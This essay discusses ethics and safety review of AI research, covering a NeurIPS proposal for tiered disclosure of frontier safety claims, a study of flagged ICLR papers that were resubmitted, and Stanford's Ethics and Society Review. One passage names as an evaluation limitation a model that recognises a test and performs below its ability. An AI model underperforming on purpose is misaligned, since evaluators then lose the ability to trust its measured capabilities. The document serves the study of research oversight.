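*AgentHarm* (2024) is a public benchmark that measures how harmful language-model agents can be, released so that others could test attacks and defences simply and reliably. Reviewers of *AgentHarm* and *Cybench* didn't have to judge a paper whose main evidence was secret, so neither case shows how ICLR would treat such a paper.

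### A proposal for three levels of disclosure

Oxford computer scientists Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a procedure for papers whose evidence is too dangerous to publish. NeurIPS has not adopted it. Their main concern is whether the evidence supports a claim that a model is safe, whereas an ethics reviewer asks whether the paper could cause harm.

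They argue that evidence is often weakest for the claims that matter most. A routine benchmark result usually comes with its test questions, but a report that experts found no added risk of biological weapons may come with only a few paragraphs of explanation. One of their examples is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations evaluated the model, but the company redacted important parts of the risk assessment and outsiders couldn't reproduce its safety claims.

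Vishwarupe and colleagues define a frontier AI safety claim as a published assertion about the safety, controllability or social risks of a highly capable general-purpose model. The claim must also be likely to influence public governance, technical standards or purchasing decisions. A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A smaller model also counts if the paper presents evidence of a dangerous capability, such as autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication, strategic deception or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

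The definition is unclear about papers that only report scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues exclude a purely descriptive result unless the paper uses it to argue that a model is fit for release, has crossed a risk threshold or has adequate safeguards. But they also include every paper that reports an evaluation of a dangerous capability, whatever the result. The team behind the invented cyberattack benchmark could therefore claim to be exempt under the first rule and still be covered by the second.

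Authors would list each safety claim and choose a level of disclosure for it:

| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase the risk | Everything others need to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but experts can review the material in confidence | Private access for the experts; a public summary and reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
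| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and why the evidence must stay secret | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a risk threshold or ready for release |

The restricted level has the most serious consequences for authors. NeurIPS would not accept a paper as an empirical paper on frontier safety if its main result depended on evidence that no outsider could examine. The authors could still describe what they did, but they would have to weaken their conclusion to what the evidence available to others could support.

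Authors would also state which version of the model they tested, the test conditions, the tools and safeguards used, and how uncertain the results are. In the first year, NeurIPS would add only five questions to its paper checklist. Most authors would need a few minutes to say that their paper makes no such claim, but others might need several hours to answer the questions. Ordinary reviewers would check that the answers were complete and coherent, but would not have to validate a biological or cyber evaluation themselves.

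A confidential panel of five to seven members would start in the second year and review at most five papers per cycle. Its members would come from universities, government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators. Academics who had received money from a leading AI company in the past two years couldn't serve, and no member could review work by anyone they had written a paper with in the past five years.

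An outside organisation with suitable expertise would host the files. It would log every access and forbid local copies, which is much stricter than the current arrangement for NeurIPS reviewers. The host would know the authors' names, but the panel would receive anonymised files. Anonymity would be hard to maintain for a company's unreleased model because the files might identify the company.

The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well the evidence supported the claim, though later readers would still have to trust the panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of work per paper, or about eight hours per member. That is enough time to read the tasks and check some of the grading, but far too little to repeat a trial with human participants.

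In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how much outsiders could check. Authors who claimed confidentiality for their material without good reason could face desk rejection.

### A claim that a chatbot gives no help with biological weapons

Suppose the team with the 40-person trial submits its paper under this proposal. The proposal covers the paper's claim because the claim concerns biological weapons. The team can't safely publish its planning tasks and model answers, so it requests controlled disclosure.

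The team must first define "meaningful" help, and it chooses an increase of more than 10 percentage points over using the internet alone. In answer to one of the new checklist questions, the team reports a confidence interval that reaches +35 points. The results therefore don't rule out meaningful help, and reviewers can see that the claim fails without opening a confidential file.

The team then repeats the trial with 300 people in each group. This time 48 people succeed with the chatbot (16%) and 45 without it (15%). The interval is now about −5 to +7 points, which rules out the increase the team had defined as meaningful, at least on this task.

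The panel would now have to judge whether the task was a good one. A biologist might find that it left out the hardest steps or required only textbook facts. The panel would also check whether the chatbot's safeguards had been switched off. If they had stayed on, the trial would have measured how well the safeguards blocked ordinary users, and someone with a jailbreak might get much more help.

Even a good trial would support only the claim that this version of the chatbot did not raise untrained people's success on these written tasks by more than 10 points. That claim wouldn't cover trained biologists, practical laboratory work or an agent that could search databases and run software. Making the team replace "no meaningful help with biological weapons" with the narrower claim would improve the paper, since a government official might otherwise rely on the broad one.

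Vishwarupe and colleagues give a similar fictional example, in which a developer claims that its model stays below a risk threshold on 2,400 private questions about weapons. The imagined panel finds the claim adequately supported but notes three limitations:

- An automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-question sample.
- The developer hadn't tested the model as an agent.
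- The developer hadn't checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

The last limitation could overturn the result, because a model that recognised the test might perform below its ability. A reader who saw only the paper's "Confidentially Reviewed" label would not know about this limitation.

It's also unclear which level of disclosure a biological claim would get. The fictional example goes to the panel, but Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that even a confidential panel might be unable to see live tests of help with such weapons. The level would presumably depend on whether a host could legally and safely receive the files. If none could, the team could report that it had run a trial but not that the chatbot was below its risk threshold.

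The proposal would be a poor way to screen papers for hazards. The panel would check that authors who asked for secrecy needed it, but it would never see the files of a team that wrongly chose public disclosure. If such a team published all its pathogen tasks, its paper would meet the reproducibility standard but might also help somebody make a weapon. Preventing this would still depend on an ordinary reviewer noticing the problem and flagging the paper.

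### Objections to the proposal

Some developers would object that they can't release their most important safety tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that confidential review doesn't require public release, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already work this way. This is a good answer for a set of test questions. If a developer can't show the material to any outsider, then under the proposal it stays secret and the developer has to limit its claim.

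A panel might also leak dangerous files or become too close to the companies it assesses. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on access logs, fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest to limit it. These rules would make it harder to find members, because many people who know how to test the newest models work for the companies that build them. Under the proposal, company researchers could advise the panel but not vote.

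Another objection is that a test done before release may not predict how a model behaves in public use. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that reproducing the test wouldn't remove this uncertainty. They want authors to state it clearly so that others can investigate it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give weaker answers on whether companies would take part. They argue that AI developers want the legitimacy of peer review, and that it would be informative if a developer could not satisfy even confidential reviewers. But a developer can publish its safety claims on its own website. The Mythos documents they use as an example were company reports and outside evaluations, so a rule for NeurIPS papers would not have applied. University researchers have fewer alternatives if they want academic credit, and might do most of the extra paperwork.

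## Whether ethics flags change the research after rejection

Reviewers who raise an ethical concern lose their influence once the conference rejects the paper, because the authors can submit it to another conference with different reviewers. The flag then changes the research only if the authors choose to act on it.

In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues reported on papers that were flagged for ethics concerns at ICLR, were not accepted, and later reappeared in public. Only 17% of the new versions contained a relevant change to the research itself.

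### Tracing 446 papers to their next version

The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of coauthors before resubmitting it, so later versions are hard to find. The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for variants of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The search returned 6,618 candidates. The researchers kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

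For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and chose one of five labels:

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Procedures include consent, oversight, access to data and the release of files. Methods include data, models, evaluations and experimental design. The 76 papers in the last three rows make up the 17%. Their authors had, for example, added safety evaluations, sought approval from a review board, removed identifying details or restricted the release of data.

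Suppose an ICLR reviewer had flagged the invented attack on email assistants because the team had not warned the affected companies. Only adding a paragraph about fraud before resubmitting would be a change of wording. Warning the companies and restricting access to the attack program would be a change of procedure, and testing a new defence would be a change of method.

Nishi and colleagues combine the first two rows of the table to conclude that 83% of resubmissions left the research unchanged. That figure includes authors who may have done what their reviewers asked, because ethics reviewers often ask for more text, and the table counts added text as a change in wording. The table shows no visible change in 49% of resubmissions.

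Four researchers assigned the labels and met regularly to keep them consistent. They don't report how often two of them, working separately, chose the same label. Some cases must have been hard to label. For example, a new sentence promising to share code only on request could count as a change in wording or a change in how the code is released.

### Concessions that disappear

To find out why authors revised so little, Nishi and colleagues read 25 complete review histories. They chose 11 in which the research appeared to have changed, 8 in which it had not, and 6 in which the authors already followed the practice in question. They picked these cases for variety, so the numbers don't measure how common each type is.

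In these histories, authors often replied to ethical criticism at length while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some partly conceded a point, then left the concession out of the next version. Nishi and colleagues infer that authors conceded points to win over reviewers and dropped the concessions once those reviewers no longer mattered. This is plausible, but Nishi and colleagues don't count how often concessions disappeared, and a team might also drop a promised paragraph because the next conference has a shorter page limit.

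The researchers also invited 25 authors to interviews, using an email that didn't suggest why papers change. None of the three who accepted described ethics flags as a reason to redirect their work. One called the resubmissions "mostly similar" apart from extra tables and metrics. Another, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

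The remaining interview shows a weakness in comparing versions of a paper. This team cut the part that reviewers had focused on and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. A comparison of the two versions would show a substantial change of method, but the interviewee called the main criticism "really about my presentation". Some of the 76 papers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the flag.

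### Whether 17% is too low or too high

With 446 papers, sampling error puts the rate between about 14% and 21%. The missing papers and the lack of a comparison group are larger sources of uncertainty.

The 446 resubmissions are only 24% of the 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. Across all 1,857, the share of projects changed or abandoned because of the flag would be 4% if none of the other 1,411 were, and 80% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone can't rule out either.

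Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that abandoned projects could make the effect of flags look too small. Giving up a dangerous project after a reviewer objects is a fuller response than any in the table, but it leaves no resubmission to find. Heavily revised projects are also easy to miss, because the search ranked candidates by how closely their titles, authors and abstracts matched the original. Other missing papers may not have been published yet. Submissions from 2026 account for 44% of the flags, and their authors had less than a year to publish a new version.

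The sample also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Some of their authors may have fixed the problem during review, so the study can't measure the effect of flags on all papers.

Mistaken flags also make the effect look too small, because authors have no reason to fix a problem that doesn't exist. At NeurIPS 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no issue in about 35% of papers. If the same share applied to the ICLR resubmissions, about 158 of the 446 would have had nothing to correct. The 76 changed papers would then be 26% of the remaining 288, assuming none of the changes followed a mistaken flag.

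The effect could look too large because there are no unflagged papers for comparison. Authors revise rejected papers anyway, and they may add a safety evaluation because a technical reviewer wanted more experiments. If 10% of similar unflagged papers changed in the same ways, flags would explain only about seven of the 17 percentage points.

A better study would pair each flagged paper with an unflagged one on the same subject and with similar scores, then have people label the changes without knowing which papers were flagged. Suitable pairs should exist, because flagging is so inconsistent that many unflagged papers probably have the same problems.

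Nishi and colleagues give no separate rate for dual-use papers, which could be higher or lower than 17%. Changes might be more common because authors can withhold an attack program more easily than collect a dataset again with proper consent. But if the finding itself is dangerous, they may be able to change only the wording.

The study suggests that when authors resubmit a flagged paper, the research is usually the same. It is still unknown how many of the changes they do make are due to the flag, or how many projects ended because of one.

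### What a rejection leaves in place

A rejection may come after the information is already public. NeurIPS allows preprints, so a team can post an attack in April, submit it in May and receive a rejection in September. The team loses a publication, but the preprint remains available to everyone, including criminals.

Conferences can also keep dangerous material public after authors remove it from a paper. ICLR keeps rejected papers online, so working prompts cut from the next version remain available in the old one. A later version can properly correct a missing consent procedure or an exaggerated claim, but people who read the earlier version will still know about the attack.

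Rejected authors can also submit their paper to another conference, which may never learn of the ethics concern. NeurIPS forbids them to submit the same work to another archival venue while it is under review, but they can withdraw it at any point. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because these could reveal who wrote it. If the next conference flagged papers as inconsistently as NeurIPS did in 2021, a flagged paper resubmitted unchanged would have about an 87% chance of not being flagged again.

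At least 446 of the 1,857 papers in the ICLR sample reappeared in public. Most had probably been rejected for scientific reasons, so their authors were not necessarily evading an ethical judgement. But authors who do want to evade one can also make a rejected paper public.

### Carrying a flag to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference could then assess the concern from scratch. The technical reviewers and area chair would not learn the earlier scores, the name of the previous conference or anyone's identity.

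This would remove authors' incentive to make promises during review and drop them afterwards, since they would expect somebody to ask about the concern again. It is also compatible with the NeurIPS rule against looking up old reviews.

The main drawback of passing flags on to later conferences would be the number of them. Reviewers flagged 1,100 ICLR submissions in 2026. If about 74% of these were not accepted, as in the whole sample, later conferences would receive some 820 flags from ICLR alone, nearly as many as NeurIPS received from its own reviewers in 2024. Many flags would be mistaken, and authors would have to respond to them repeatedly. Conferences could avoid much of this by passing on only the concerns that an ethics reviewer or program chair had confirmed.

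Honest disclosure would be harder to ensure. Program chairs could check disclosures about ICLR papers because the reviews are public, but NeurIPS and ICML don't release rejected papers without the authors' consent. Those conferences would have to exchange confidential records, just as ICML already offers to share its list of people who broke its peer-review policy. Authors could still avoid the rule by choosing a venue that hadn't adopted it or by publishing only a preprint.

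Nishi and colleagues propose matching reviewers to papers better, which might lead authors to take criticism more seriously. But this would not have helped the interviewee who complained that reviewers repeated objections to text the authors had already revised, and even an expert reviewer cannot change an experiment that is already over.

### Review before the research begins

For that reason, Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review the ethics of projects early. Researchers would have to submit a plan before a full paper, while they could still change their data collection or experiments.

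It would be awkward for a conference to review projects before they become papers, because it would have to assess many that never do, and researchers would have to reveal their ideas to possible competitors. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate unintended consequences, notes that researchers may hesitate to discuss unpublished ideas. It suggests instead that funders require an analysis of possible consequences with each proposal, and that institutions employ a technology ethics adviser whom researchers can consult regularly. Cranor and colleagues similarly suggest that a conference or professional organisation could recruit experts for authors to consult. Voluntary advice is easier to organise than compulsory review, but researchers who haven't thought about misuse are unlikely to ask for it.

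University review boards could assess the ethics of research earlier, as NAACL's chairs suggested, but US federal rules limit what they can consider. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes the regulation under which boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This restriction excludes most dual-use concerns.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

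Stanford set up a separate review for these wider risks in 2020 and made it a condition of funding. Its partner is the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which does not release a grant until the researchers complete the process. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it worked in the first year:

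1. Researchers submitted a short statement with their grant proposal, describing the risks to society and what they would do about them.
2. HAI judged the proposals on merit and passed on only those it wanted to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a complementary background. They scored their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments.
4. The panel either approved the project or asked for a response, sometimes more than once.
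5. The panel made a recommendation to HAI, which kept the final decision.

The instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* give a dual-use example in which employers or authoritarian governments use a new sensing technology for surveillance. As a remedy, the instructions suggest running the software on the user's device and keeping all the data there. A team can plan for this at the start, but would have to rebuild much of a finished system to add it later.

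In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. In a survey about the smaller grants, 15 of 26 respondents (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their research, though five of the 15 chose only "somewhat agree". With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%.

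Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made, and one of these had reworked the project's main question around privacy. Six said it was too early to tell. Another thought the review could have changed the project, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

The gap between those four out of 16, or 25%, and the 17% in the ICLR study is weak evidence that early review works better. The Stanford figure depends on what a few volunteers said about themselves, while Nishi and colleagues compared documents. Bernstein and colleagues also did not measure how the researchers approached ethics before the review, and some researchers had applied for the grant because it included a review. The better evidence for early review is that some researchers could still change their plans.

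### Dual-use projects at Stanford

In the first year, researchers mentioned dual use in ten of the 35 statements for smaller grants, and panel members raised it as a new concern in eight projects. Stanford HAI (2024) later reported a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the HAI projects reviewed.

Identifying a risk was easier than deciding what to do about it. One team planned to analyse satellite and similar images for environmental purposes and recognised that intelligence agencies might use its models for mass surveillance. It argued that the project added little to the risk because these agencies could already collect the data they needed. The panel questioned that assumption and pointed out that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but didn't require the team to reply. A conference reviewer would have had much the same argument with the team at a later stage of the project.

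Another proposal, for software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, closely resembled the drug-discovery case that produced designs for nerve agents. HAI reports that the examples in the statement's instructions led the researchers to realise that others could use the software to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate.

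They then went back to the panel for help, which led Stanford researchers to write a framework for limiting misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) reports that the framework recommends measures such as restricted access and includes ways to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits. David Magnus, who helps lead the review, said that researchers had been asking how to prevent misuse but "had no idea of what to do". If the people designing a project don't know how to prevent its misuse, a conference reviewer with two weeks and four other papers to read is unlikely to work it out.

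The panel's first members came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine and philosophy, but Bernstein and colleagues don't mention specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons. One researcher complained that the panel's comments didn't show how serious each problem was. The conferences' written rules don't show this either.

### How far funding review can reach

According to Stanford HAI, the Stanford review had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and more than $67 million in funding by November 2024. These numbers are evidence that the process can continue for years, but they don't measure whether researchers kept their commitments or whether the finished work was safer.

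Stanford HAI could check this when a grant ends. Its *2026 Seed Grants* still requires an ethics statement and counts the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. Researchers must file a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call doesn't require them to cover the risks they promised to reduce. Adding those risks to the report would take very little effort and provide the missing evidence.

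The programme is also small and limited to Stanford. HAI expected to award about 25 of these grants, worth up to $75,000 each. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports that 272 teams competed in the previous round and 29 won. Because the panel normally sees only the proposals that HAI wants to fund, most applicants would get no feedback from it. A team that disliked the panel's conditions could look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues cite this as a protection for academic freedom, but it also means that the panel can't stop a dangerous project.

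Larger funders could reach many more researchers. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's research programme applied an ethics procedure to every proposal it considered funding. Applicants filled in a checklist, and two or more outside experts examined the proposals that went on to full screening. In the United States, the National Science Foundation used its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* to ask how it could include ethical and security concerns when assessing proposals. HAI replied that the foundation already asks applicants how their work might benefit society and could ask about harm in the same place.

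Even a national requirement would miss some of the papers that conferences worry about most. Companies pay for their own research, and a student can find a new way around a chatbot's safeguards with a laptop and an ordinary account. Funded projects also change direction, and a team may discover a dangerous capability that wasn't in the proposal. In these cases, the conference may still be the first outside body to consider the risks.
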